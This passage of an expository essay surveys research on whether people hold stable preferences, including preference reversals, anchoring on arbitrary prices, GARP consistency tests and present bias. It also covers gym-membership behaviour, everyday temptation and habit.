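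Compatibility should also affect preferences when there is no risk. In another study, people considered two payments, $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. When they chose between them, 74% took the earlier payment, but when they named the immediate sum they would accept for each, 75% named a higher sum for the later one.

Schkade and Johnson used a computer to record how long people looked at each part of a bet. People who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while people who did not reverse showed little difference. Similarly, one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the size of the prize when bidding, which gave him "two different perspectives on the problem".

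The right-hand column involves what Slovic and colleagues call prominence, which means that people give the most important feature more weight when they choose than when they set a matching value. They asked people about two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives.

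Slovic limits the theory to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgery and gambles. It does not imply that Ana forms familiar preferences, such as whether she likes coffee, anew each time she chooses.

### Sensible prices around an arbitrary start

In the experiments described so far, people gave conflicting answers. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that people's answers were consistent with one another even though an irrelevant number had influenced all of them.

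In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. A random device decided which answer counted, so either could lead to a real purchase. Students whose final digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

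A fifth of that class is only eleven students, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The next experiments used a product with no market price that people could try before pricing it. In one, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second noise. Some then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Afterwards everyone named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for 40. All groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between them did not close over nine trials.

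Another experiment varied the order of the noises. One group priced 100 seconds of noise first, then 300, then 600, and the average price it asked rose from $3.78 to $5.56 to $7.15. Another group priced the same noises in the opposite order, and its average fell from $5.16 for 600 seconds to $3.65 for 300 and $2.01 for 100. Each group's prices were sensible by themselves, since they were higher for longer noises, but the two groups' average prices for the same 300 seconds differed by almost $2.

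Ariely and colleagues explain this with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. When asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she has no settled answer, but she has to give one and says yes. From then on she remembers that an ordinary bottle is worth at least $25 to her, so a rare one must be worth more. She could easily have said no at first, but her answer constrains all her later ones.

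Another experiment supports this account over the idea that people treat each suggested price as information. People heard three different noises, with suggested prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents in either rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three prices. Those who started with 90 cents still asked for more (63 cents) than those who started with 10 (45 cents), even though the last price suggested to them was 10 cents and the last one suggested to the other group was 90.

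This is the most important of the three findings for whether people are goal-optimisers, because observers usually discover that a person has no fixed ranking when her choices are inconsistent. Someone who starts from an arbitrary number, but remembers her past choices and keeps later ones in line with them, could satisfy transitivity perfectly and pass a consistency test such as GARP. Whole markets can also look orderly without fixed preferences behind them. Ariely and colleagues cite Gary Becker's 1962 observation that shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a good when its price rose.

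The range of acceptable prices resembles the preferential gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Like an agent following Thornley's policy for such gaps, the wine buyer keeps her later choices consistent with her earlier ones by remembering them, even though she has no complete ranking of the options.

The arbitrariness had limits. The starting number had no detectable effect on how people ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. They apparently knew how unpleasant the noise was but not what it was worth in money. Money was not the only source of difficulty, though, since a suggested duration also changed how much noise people would endure to avoid drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up paper, raises the stronger possibility that people do not reliably know whether an experience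 is pleasant.

Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment about a decade later and found a weaker effect. The original studies therefore show that orderly prices can have an arbitrary basis, but they are a poor guide to how much of an ordinary shopper's behaviour has such a basis.

### Slips, difficulty and confusion

Defenders of stored preferences can reply that people have a ranking but report it badly. The simplest version is that they make random slips. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this by supposing that a proportion *p* of people truly prefer the safer bet, and that people misreport their preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The answers fall into four groups, shown here with their shares in the first experiment:

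- *a*: the person chooses the safer bet and prices it higher (0.085);
- *b*: the person chooses the safer bet but prices the riskier one higher (0.425);
- *c*: the person chooses the riskier bet but prices the safer one higher (0.031);
- *d*: the person chooses the riskier bet and prices it higher (0.459).

If slips are the only source of inconsistency, the two error rates cancel out of the algebra and leave

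p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half, so no value of *p* fits the data. The other two experiments also gave impossible values. Random slips would have produced many more reversals of the opposite kind.

Errors need not be random, however. When a problem is hard, people may take shortcuts that push them all in the same direction. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for such errors in well-known attitudes to risk. People tend to pay more than the average payoff for a small chance of a gain and less than it for a large chance, and they show the opposite pattern with losses. They also tend to give losses more weight than gains. Economists often treat these patterns as tastes, and Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes them mathematically.

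Oprea described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. In one, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. The lottery paid the contents of one box opened at random. Oprea also offered a "mirror" that paid the average of all 100 boxes, or $22.50 for certain. The mirror involved no risk, so any valuation other than $22.50 was a mistake. Yet the 184 people in the main experiment misvalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries. The pattern for gains and losses was about 97% as strong in mirrors, and the extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one usually did so in the other.

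Presumably everyone in the experiment preferred more money to less, yet they still gave distorted values, so a distorted answer does not prove that a person lacks a preference. But Oprea also found that changing the method of asking altered people's valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. That fits Slovic's view that people construct their answers from the task, even when there is a correct answer.

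Critics argued that Oprea's subjects had misunderstood the mirrors. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75% of the subjects made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly, but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the research methods blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that Oprea had not explained how complexity would lead to the same predictions as prospect theory.

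Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the result disappears in the smaller group only at the median. The group's mean valuations still show the pattern in mirrors, and Oprea argues that the median summarises these data poorly. Both descriptions can be accurate if most people who understood the task valued mirrors correctly while a minority made large errors in the same direction.

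A larger study mostly supports the critics, although it examined other patterns. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 4,000 people on caution over small stakes and the common ratio effect. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 illustration of the common ratio effect, 78% of people preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. When both chances were cut to a quarter of their original values, 58% preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. This combination of preferences violates the independence axiom.

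Bernheim and colleagues found both patterns in risk-free tasks as well as risky ones, as Oprea would expect. But when they made the absence of risk more obvious, or counted only the tasks people had understood, the patterns became much weaker in the risk-free tasks and stayed strong in the risky ones. Confusion about the risk-free tasks therefore seems to explain much of the resemblance between the two. Some people may have a definite attitude to risk that expected utility theory cannot represent, so violating one of its axioms does not show that a person made up a preference on the spot or miscalculated.

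Another approach is to ask people how sure they are of their choices. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber study cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether a choice is the best one for them, and link it to choices that respond too weakly to changes in a problem's details. Bernheim and colleagues found that people who report such doubt often don't think they might have chosen badly, which limits its use as a sign of error. Some people reported low confidence because a gamble might turn out badly, and others because they were nearly indifferent or unsure which standard to judge the options by. We would expect that last kind of doubt from someone with no stored preference.

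### Telling a missing preference from a misread one

Repetition can rule out random error, since slips should average out. In an interview transcript published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student had chosen the safer of two bets all three times. Yet he had priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. More repetitions would not have brought his prices into line with his choices, nor could they have shown whether he lacked a ranking or was making the same mistake each time.

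A better test is to give people different starting prices and then make the task easier. If Ana has a stored price for listening to 30 seconds of noise, then practice, clear instructions and time to think should bring her close to it, whether the experimenter starts with 10 cents or 50. Her choices should also come to match the prices she states. If she has no stored price, she may become just as consistent, but around a price that depends on the starting one. The experimenter must not teach everyone the same formula, because that alone could make their answers agree.

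By this test, the people who lost $10 on the paired gambles had a preference for more money but misapplied it, since everyone chose the option with more money once Tversky and Kahneman added the gambles together. The people who priced the noise seem more likely to have had no stored price. They had heard the noise, they had little to calculate, and the groups' prices still differed after nine trials. But they seem to have ranked the noise consistently against other annoyances, so a person can have a stored preference for one comparison and none for another.

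Preference reversals are harder to classify. When Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed students who had reversed, most changed an answer, perhaps because they had recognised a mistake. But the interviewers had urged them to resolve the conflict, and students without a stored ranking could have done that by forming a preference on the spot. In a clearer experiment, interviewers would press one group to reconsider their prices and another to reconsider their choices. If both groups settled on the same bet, that would be evidence that they had held a ranking all along.

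## How consistent people's choices are when tested

Preference reversals and framing effects appear when an experimenter asks the same question in two different ways. In a simpler test, the experimenter keeps the question the same, varies only the prices, and checks whether a single ranking of the options could explain all of a person's choices. Thousands of people have taken such tests, and most came fairly close to passing.

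### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost her no more. If she is maximising a utility function, she likes her basket at least as much as the other. If the other was strictly cheaper, she must like hers more, because otherwise she could have bought the cheaper one and spent the change on extra goods. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of purchases shows that basket A is at least as good as basket Z, she must never buy Z when A is strictly cheaper, because her preferences would then form a circle.

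Ana breaks the rule in two weeks of shopping for packets of tea and coffee:

| Week | Price of tea | Price of coffee | What Ana buys | What she pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | £10 | £8 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | £10 | £8 |

Her first purchase shows that she prefers the basket with more coffee, and her second shows the opposite. If the prices kept alternating, a trader could exploit her by buying each basket for £8 in the week she didn't want it and selling it to her for £10 in the week she did, making £4 on every £20 she spent.

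Any shopper who maximises utility, and always prefers more to less, will pass GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the more surprising converse in 1967. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the theorem in full. If a finite set of purchases passes GARP, there is a continuous utility function, rising with the amount of every good, that explains them all. To find it, we look for a utility level *u* and a positive number *λ* for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

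u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − cost of basket t at the prices of t)

Here λ(t) acts as the value of an extra pound at the time of purchase *t*. For Ana, the two conditions are u(2) ≤ u(1) − 2λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − 2λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ(1) − 2λ(2). Both λs are positive, so this is impossible and no such utility function exists.

The test needs the assumption that more is better. Without it, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, any set of purchases fits a utility function that gives all baskets the same number, so nobody could fail. A limit on outcomes made failure possible in the same way for the twitching creature. GARP is undemanding in other ways. It does not include the independence axiom, so people can pass it even if their attitudes to risk conflict with expected utility theory.

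GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so Afriat devised a score, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). We choose a number *e* between 0 and 1, and count a purchase as evidence of a preference only if the other basket cost at most *e* times what the shopper spent. Lowering *e* discards the weakest evidence first, and the CCEI is the highest value of *e* at which the contradictions disappear. Each of Ana's rejected baskets cost 0.8 times what she paid. With *e* above 0.8, her purchases still contradict each other, but at exactly 0.8 she could be indifferent between the baskets, so her CCEI is 0.8. Economists often take this to mean that she wastes at most 20% of her budget. But the score depends on the worst contradiction, so a shopper who made one bad pair of choices among fifty could score the same as someone who made many.

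### How people score

A high consistency score is impressive only if people could easily have contradicted themselves. If one budget lets a shopper buy everything another does and more, her choices from the two cannot contradict each other. Budgets in ordinary markets rarely cross in a way that allows a contradiction, so experimenters give people many budgets that do, and compare their scores with those of simulated choosers who pick at random.

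In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2011) gave such a test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person saw 25 lines, one at a time on a screen, and chose a point on each. Each point split money between two accounts, and the line's slope set how much one account lost when money was added to the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid out one of its two accounts with equal probability.

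The average CCEI was 0.881, against 0.659 for the random choosers. About 23% of the participants had no violations at all, and 45% scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian suggested. More than half scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the random choosers. People under 35 averaged 0.920, and people 65 or over averaged 0.843.

Choi and colleagues (2014) also compared the scores with household wealth. When the person who managed a household's money scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and family structure. Also allowing for a measure of conscientiousness barely changed this difference. They concluded in the *American Economic Review* that the test captures a decision-making ability that applies across domains.

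That conclusion may be too strong. The panel had no measure of IQ, so the score could partly reflect general intelligence. Nitsch and three colleagues (2022) also found that such scores had low reliability in eight datasets covering more than 1,600 people. Someone who scored higher than her neighbour once might well score lower the next time. Unreliable scores can still be related to wealth across hundreds of households, but they are a poor basis for calling one person more rational than another.

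The Dutch participants did much worse on a stricter test. The two accounts were equally likely to pay, so someone who cared only about amounts and chances should have treated them alike. Someone who chose 30 points in the first account and 60 in the second should have chosen 60 and 30 when the prices were swapped. Choi and colleagues added this mirror image of every choice to each person's data. The average score fell to 0.733, and only 2% of people had no violations. Most people's choices were close to fitting some ranking, but often not one that makes sense for someone who only wants money.

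Physicians are the most consistent group among these studies. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, Li, Casalino and colleagues (2022) asked 284 American physicians to divide money between themselves and an anonymous stranger 50 times, and changed the cost of giving each time. The physicians' average CCEI was 0.96 and their median was 0.998. A broad sample of 993 American adults averaged 0.86 in an equivalent experiment, and random choosers averaged 0.60. The physicians were volunteers from medical groups that agreed to take part, so other physicians may score differently.

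Selfish and generous people can both score 1 for consistency, and the physicians differed in how much they valued the stranger's payoff. About a third gave it at least as much weight as their own, and the rest favoured themselves.

### One ranking or several

People whose choices are consistent within each of two tasks can still be inconsistent across them. In *For Love or Reward?*, Porter and Adams (2015) had 190 adults in Oxford divide tokens between themselves and a parent, and between themselves and an anonymous stranger, using 11 different budgets for each recipient. 91% passed GARP with their parents and 89% with strangers. But when Porter and Adams pooled each person's choices, as if the recipient made no difference, 73% failed, and the violations were much more severe.

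On average, people gave strangers about 30% regardless of what giving cost. They gave parents about 70% when giving was cheap and 30% when it was expensive. Thirty-two people kept everything when playing with a stranger but maximised the combined payoff when playing with a parent.

Few of us would call this irrational. Ten pounds for a mother and ten pounds for a stranger are different outcomes, and one ranking can cover both if it distinguishes between them. Porter and Adams therefore conclude that most people treat the two kinds of giving as separate goods. Gustafsson faced the same difficulty with money pumps when deciding which differences between outcomes a person may reasonably care about.

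It arises again in a study of moral judgement. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, described a war that one country is certain to win. Bombing civilians would end it sooner and save soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, avoiding all bombing would cost the lives of 6 million soldiers, while killing 4 million civilians would save almost all of them, and people could also choose a number in between. The 1,745 participants judged 21 scenarios with different numbers. They then judged the same 21 with a changed story, in which either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. (Half met the changed story first.)

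Between 71% and 78% of people never violated GARP within a version of the story. Random responders typically made 61 violations. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people who reacted to the numbers as the real participants did on average, but whose answers to different scenarios were independent of one another. These simulated people typically made 45 violations. Someone who always refuses to bomb cannot violate GARP, so the people who chose compromises are a better test, and 58–64% of them had no violations.

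The ranking changed with the story. On a scale where 0.5 means equal concern for civilians and soldiers, the average weight on civilians was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind builds a temporary ranking for each situation, uses it and then lets it fade. If so, people can construct a preference on the spot and still apply it consistently. But the data would fit equally well if people had one lasting ranking that depends on who consented to the war, and choices alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

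### Where the inconsistency comes from

Someone with one stable goal can still fail GARP by making a single mistake. Guzmán and colleagues took the answers of participants with no violations and changed one of each person's 21 answers at random. About 60% of these simulated people then failed GARP, although each had a ranking that explained the other 20 answers perfectly. *The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality* concludes that someone whose choices keep breaking GARP can't be pursuing one stable goal, but this follows only if the person never makes mistakes.

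Perfect consistency is even rarer in longer tests. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) scanned the brains of 33 people while each made 108 choices between pairs of accounts like those in the Dutch study. None of them passed GARP, but the median participant made 59 violations, compared with more than 4,500 for the median random chooser.

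Kurtz-David and colleagues devised a measure of how much each choice added to a person's inconsistency. Several brain regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, were more active during choices that added more. The same regions were also more active when the person valued the chosen lottery more. The researchers suggest that the brain's estimate of value varies randomly from moment to moment, and that large fluctuations produce inconsistent choices. A correlation between brain activity and inconsistency can't establish this, but studying people with brain damage is another way to test it.

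Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, studied 13 people with such damage. Like earlier researchers, they found that these patients choose in cycles (A over B, B over C, and C over A) more often than healthy people do, in about 10% of cases against 6%. But a cycle can come either from circular preferences or from an orderly ranking that changes between choices.

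To tell these apart, Yu and colleagues had people choose between the same pairs of artworks, chocolate bars and gambles 15 times. If a person always chooses by some orderly ranking, even one that varies at random, then for any three options

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

where P is the proportion of times the person makes that choice. Someone with fixed circular preferences scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 and fails. None of the 13 patients significantly violated these conditions in any category, although a few of the healthy people did. A statistical model of their choices and response times also showed that the patients' preferences were more variable. This fits the idea that the region helps to keep values steady, but people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe also made more cycles than healthy people, so the effect may not be specific to it.

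The result supports a weaker kind of coherence than having one fixed goal. Suppose Ana's ranking of three drinks changes from moment to moment, and is equally likely to be tea, coffee, juice; coffee, juice, tea; or juice, tea, coffee. She will choose tea over coffee two times in three, and likewise coffee over juice and juice over tea. She therefore chooses tea over juice one time in three, so her total is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which satisfies the condition. But because her ranking changes, her usual choices go round in a circle, like those of the board on which Alice, Bob and Carol vote.

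Memory might also affect consistency, since people may have to recall what they want before they can choose it. Nitsch and Kalenscher (2021), in *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, showed students a tilted cube, hid it for up to 30 seconds, and asked which of five other cubes came closest to it. Longer delays weakened the students' memories but did not make their choices less consistent. But their choices were no more consistent than random ones to begin with, so the experiment could hardly have detected a decline.

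Nitsch and Kalenscher also describe a study by Levin and colleagues in which people aged 65 or over rated foods and then chose between them. Those with poorer memories more often chose a food they had rated lower, but their choices were no less transitive than other participants'. A test based on choices alone would have missed this conflict between ratings and choices.

Tiredness may make preferences less stable. *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* measured people's attitudes to risky gains twice. The two measurements correlated at 0.94 among rested people and 0.56 among people who had done tiring mental work in between. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, so it needs a new test. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* found no significant effect of hunger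 on GARP scores.

### What a pass proves

In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023), Katzen, Chung and colleagues tested whether the feeding of this microscopic worm, which has 302 neurons, satisfies GARP. They partly restrained single worms in a tiny device with channels and offered them two kinds of bacteria, one of which makes worms grow faster. By varying how plentiful each food was, they changed how much of one a worm gave up to eat the other, as prices do for a shopper. They used electrical recordings to measure how much the worms ate.

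The worms' choices met the conditions for maximising utility, and a utility function that economists often use for human consumers fitted them well. The worms partly learned their preferences, and this learning depended on dopamine. But they reached the better food by a simple movement. As a worm crawls, its head swings from side to side, and it bends further towards the side where an attractive smell is getting stronger.

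Katzen and colleagues say that passing GARP does not establish that an animal reasons. It also does not establish that the animal represents a goal. The worm's neurons may encode something like the value of each food. Katzen and colleagues found that the responses of smell-sensitive neurons to the two foods differed more after the worms had eaten them, but they had to examine the neurons to find this and could not have learned it from the pattern of choices.

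A person can also get a perfect score by following a simple rule. Suppose Ana always spends half her money on tea and half on coffee, whatever they cost. At the prices in the earlier example, she buys 5 packets of tea and 2.5 of coffee in the first week, and 2.5 of tea and 5 of coffee in the second. Each basket would have cost £12.50 in the other week, which is more than she had, so her choices don't contradict each other. She will pass GARP at any prices, because her rule always maximises the number of packets of tea multiplied by the number of packets of coffee, even if she has never thought about multiplying them. One participant in Kurtz-David and colleagues' scanner study divided tokens in roughly this way.

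Someone in the Dutch experiment who put everything into the first account every time would also have a CCEI of 1, even though that account was often the more expensive one and no more likely to pay. About 2.5% of the participants almost always chose the same end of the line. Orderly choices can also start from an arbitrary number, as they did for the people who priced unpleasant noises.

Even when a person has a ranking, a finite set of choices may not reveal which one, as Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* notes. For example, many utility functions may fit a person's 25 divisions of money between two accounts, and these functions can predict different choices in a case the experimenter never offered. The 25 choices also don't show whether the person would rank jobs, friends or holidays as consistently.

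Some evidence suggests that the preferences people show in these tests last. Li and colleagues cite a study in which American adults took the same sharing test in 2013 and 2016. How generous people were in 2013, and how they balanced equality against the total payout, strongly predicted the same measures in 2016.

Someone with a stable attitude to sharing can still drop a plan after twenty minutes. Ana's choices could pass GARP both before and after she switched from writing to checking her messages. Pooling the two sets of choices might reveal the change, but not which ranking she had wanted to act on.

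## Acting against one's own plans: impulse, habit and situation

Ana could have dropped her plan to write until noon for several reasons, even if she had learned nothing new. Perhaps reading her messages was a pleasure she could have at once, while the finished draft was weeks away. She may have picked up the phone out of habit, without expecting anything from it. Or her situation may have mattered more than her character, because the phone was in view and a colleague at the next desk was already scrolling. All three explanations fit the LessWrong commenter's claim that people do what they are compelled to do in the moment, but they lead to different predictions.

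### Present bias

Economists usually model impulse as present bias, which is extra weight given to whatever is available now. In the most widely used version, a person values a series of present and future rewards as

U = u(0) + β × (δ × u(1) + δ² × u(2) + δ³ × u(3) + …)

Here u(0) is the utility she gets today, u(1) the utility she gets tomorrow, and so on. The number δ is an ordinary discount factor, which shrinks a reward a little more with each day of delay. The number β shrinks every future reward by the same proportion, whether it comes tomorrow or next year. If β is 1, she has no present bias.

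Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1, so that Ana does no other discounting. She can have a reward of 10 on one day or 15 the day after. A month ahead, both rewards are in the future, so she values them at 5 and 7.5 and plans to wait for the larger one. When the first day arrives, the 10 counts in full but the 15 is still a day away and counts as 7.5, so she takes the 10, although neither reward has changed.

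Impatience alone would not make Ana abandon her plan. If β were 1 and δ were 0.6, she would value 15 tomorrow at 9 and take the 10 today, but she would have planned to do that a month earlier too, because the extra month reduces the value of both rewards in the same proportion. With δ at 1, she drops a plan to wait only if the immediate reward is smaller than the later one but larger than β times the later one. If the later reward is 15, the immediate reward must be between 7.5 and 15 when β is 0.5, and between 14.25 and 15 when β is 0.95.

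Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, looked for such reversals in what people ate at work. They offered 200 employees of banks, shops and other organisations in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered the following week, and asked each person to choose from fruit, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. A week later they came back with all the snacks and asked what people wanted now, without mentioning the earlier choice.

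In Read and van Leeuwen's illustration, a healthy snack such as an apple gives 25 units of utility when eaten and 200 later, while an unhealthy one such as a chocolate bar gives 100 when eaten and 100 later. If β, the weight on future utility relative to present utility, is 0.5, a person choosing in advance values the healthy snack at 112.5 and the unhealthy one at 100. At the moment of eating, the values are 125 and 150, so the person now prefers the unhealthy snack.

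In the experiment, 99 of the 200 employees planned to have fruit. About 70 of those 99 took an unhealthy snack when it was in front of them, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. New information is an unlikely explanation, because people who had learned something during the week, such as what was for dinner, should have switched in both directions. Misjudging how hungry they would be doesn't fully explain the switching either. The researchers made some visits straight after lunch and others late in the afternoon, and people they visited at the same time of day on both occasions still switched.

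Hunger did influence the plans, however. When people chose a snack to eat just after lunch the next week, 44% of those who were hungry chose an unhealthy one, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. How someone feels when making a plan can therefore affect it, so a plan is not always a calm judgement that a later impulse overrides.

The experiment also removed something that might have kept people to their plans. Many of the employees felt that they ought to take the snack they had first chosen, but the researchers reminded them that they could have any they liked. Outside the experiment, most people who plan to have an apple aren't offered a Mars bar and told that they are free to take it.

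Other experiments have found much less present bias. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In these experiments, people divide a reward or a chore between an earlier and a later date, at several interest rates. Researchers estimate β from how the division changes when the earlier date is today. In Imai and colleagues' 2019 working paper, β averaged about 0.95 overall, 0.98 for money and 0.88 for tedious work. They could not distinguish the average for money from no present bias.

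With β at 0.88, Ana would give up 15 tomorrow only for something worth more than 13.2 today, so she would mostly break plans that were close calls to begin with. Even 0.88 may exaggerate her bias, because Imai and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to report results that showed present bias. Their three corrections for this put β for work at 0.90, 0.93 and 0.99.

Money is a poor test of impulse, though, since few people spend a payment the moment they receive it. Someone with savings can choose the larger, later sum and still buy lunch today. Deciding how to divide up a dull task is also different from resisting a chocolate bar within reach. The low averages therefore don't contradict the snack experiment, but they do count against treating present bias as one fixed number across all of a person's decisions. The estimates differed mainly because of the type of reward.

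### Plans that people expect to keep

Someone who knows she won't go to the gym can avoid paying for it. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, members could pay at least $70 a month for unlimited visits or buy ten visits for $100. Those who paid a monthly fee without an employer subsidy went a little more than four times a month. In their first six months, they paid over $17 a visit on average, and 80% would have saved money by paying per visit.

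They were also slow to cancel, with an average of more than two full months between a member's last visit and the end of the contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated that someone who has stopped going and is losing $2.33 a day should delay cancelling by no more than about four days, even if writing the cancellation letter is a nuisance. Members on monthly contracts were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed to a year, although the monthly members had paid extra for the right to leave at any time.

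DellaVigna and Malmendier favour the explanation that members were overconfident about how much self-control they would have, or how easy they would find exercise. But pushy sales staff could also explain most of the findings. Some members may also have chosen the flat fee deliberately, hoping they would go more often if each visit was free.

Forecasts help distinguish these explanations. In a survey of 48 people in a Californian shopping mall, gym users expected to make 9.5 visits in the following month, while members in the club records averaged 4.17. When DellaVigna and Malmendier asked the 48 to imagine going only five times a month, 30 preferred to pay by the visit. The size of the error is somewhat uncertain because the forecasts and the visits came from different people. Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes an experiment that followed the same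 people throughout. The 836 new gym members predicted an average of three visits a week, but they made two in the first week and were down to one a week after eight weeks. Offering some of them gift cards for going hardly helped.

People also fail to follow through on many other intentions, though gyms could be an extreme case. In a review of the research, *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016), the psychologists Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb concluded that people carry out about half of their intentions.

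By itself, that figure doesn't show that intentions affect behaviour, because a person may intend to do something she would have done anyway. Webb and Sheeran addressed this problem in 2006 by pooling 47 experiments in which researchers changed people's intentions and then recorded their behaviour. When intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, behaviour rose by 0.36. Behaviour changed much less than intentions did, but if people acted only on what they felt like doing at the time, changing their intentions beforehand should have made no difference.

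### Desires that people resist

A failed plan is easy to remember, so people may overestimate how often they give in to impulses. Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, tried to count how often this happens. For a week, 205 adults carried devices that beeped several times a day. At each beep, they reported whether they had a desire then or had felt one in the past half hour. If so, they rated its strength and reported whether it conflicted with their goals, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had acted on it.

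Participants reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat, sleep or drink. Of these, 53% did not conflict with any goal, and only 9% conflicted strongly. Someone who eats lunch because she is hungry, for example, acts on a momentary desire without acting against her plans.

People tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on 17% of those, and on about 70% of the desires they did not try to resist. So only about 7% of all desires were ones that people tried to resist but acted on anyway.

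The strongest desires are the best test of whether desires compel people to act. Participants gave about 6% of their desires the top rating, which the researchers had labelled "irresistible". Hofmann and colleagues estimate that when people tried to resist a desire of this strength, they acted on it only 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the weakest desires. When people did not resist, they were no more likely to act on strong desires than on weak ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply act on their strongest urge.

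These figures probably overstate somewhat how well people resist their desires. A person who is resisting a cigarette at the beep may smoke it an hour later. Participants also reported their resistance and its outcome together, so some may have said they had resisted a desire because they hadn't acted on it. However, the researchers counted even partial indulgence, such as eating a corner of a chocolate bar, as acting on a desire, which makes people look less successful.

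Wenzel et al. (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, cite results from Hofmann and colleagues as evidence that people with good self-control are not necessarily better at resisting a desire once they have it. Such people do report fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals. One explanation, which Hofmann and colleagues took from an earlier meta-analysis, is that self-control works mainly through routines that keep temptation away. If Ana always leaves her phone in the kitchen before she starts to write, she has nothing to resist, and her consistency depends on that habit.

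### Habit

A habit is a response that a familiar setting prompts automatically because the person has learned to associate the two. In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) asked people to record every hour what they were doing, thinking and feeling. Behaviour counted as habitual if a person did it almost every day in a stable setting. People tended to think about something else during habitual behaviour, but about what they were doing during other behaviour.

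Habit can start an action, or it can help someone carry out an action they started deliberately. For example, a driver may decide to go to a new restaurant and then change gear without thinking. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *How habitual is everyday life?*. Six times a day for a week, they asked 105 people in Britain and Australia what they were doing, whether they had started it out of habit, whether they were carrying it out by habit, and whether they had intended to do it. Habit had started 65% of the actions and helped people carry out 88%, and 76% matched an intention.

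The 88% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it includes any action that habit assisted even in part. For example, an article on the website Silicon Canals points out that a jogger on an unfamiliar route still moves her legs automatically. The 65% figure is more relevant to whether people choose what they do.

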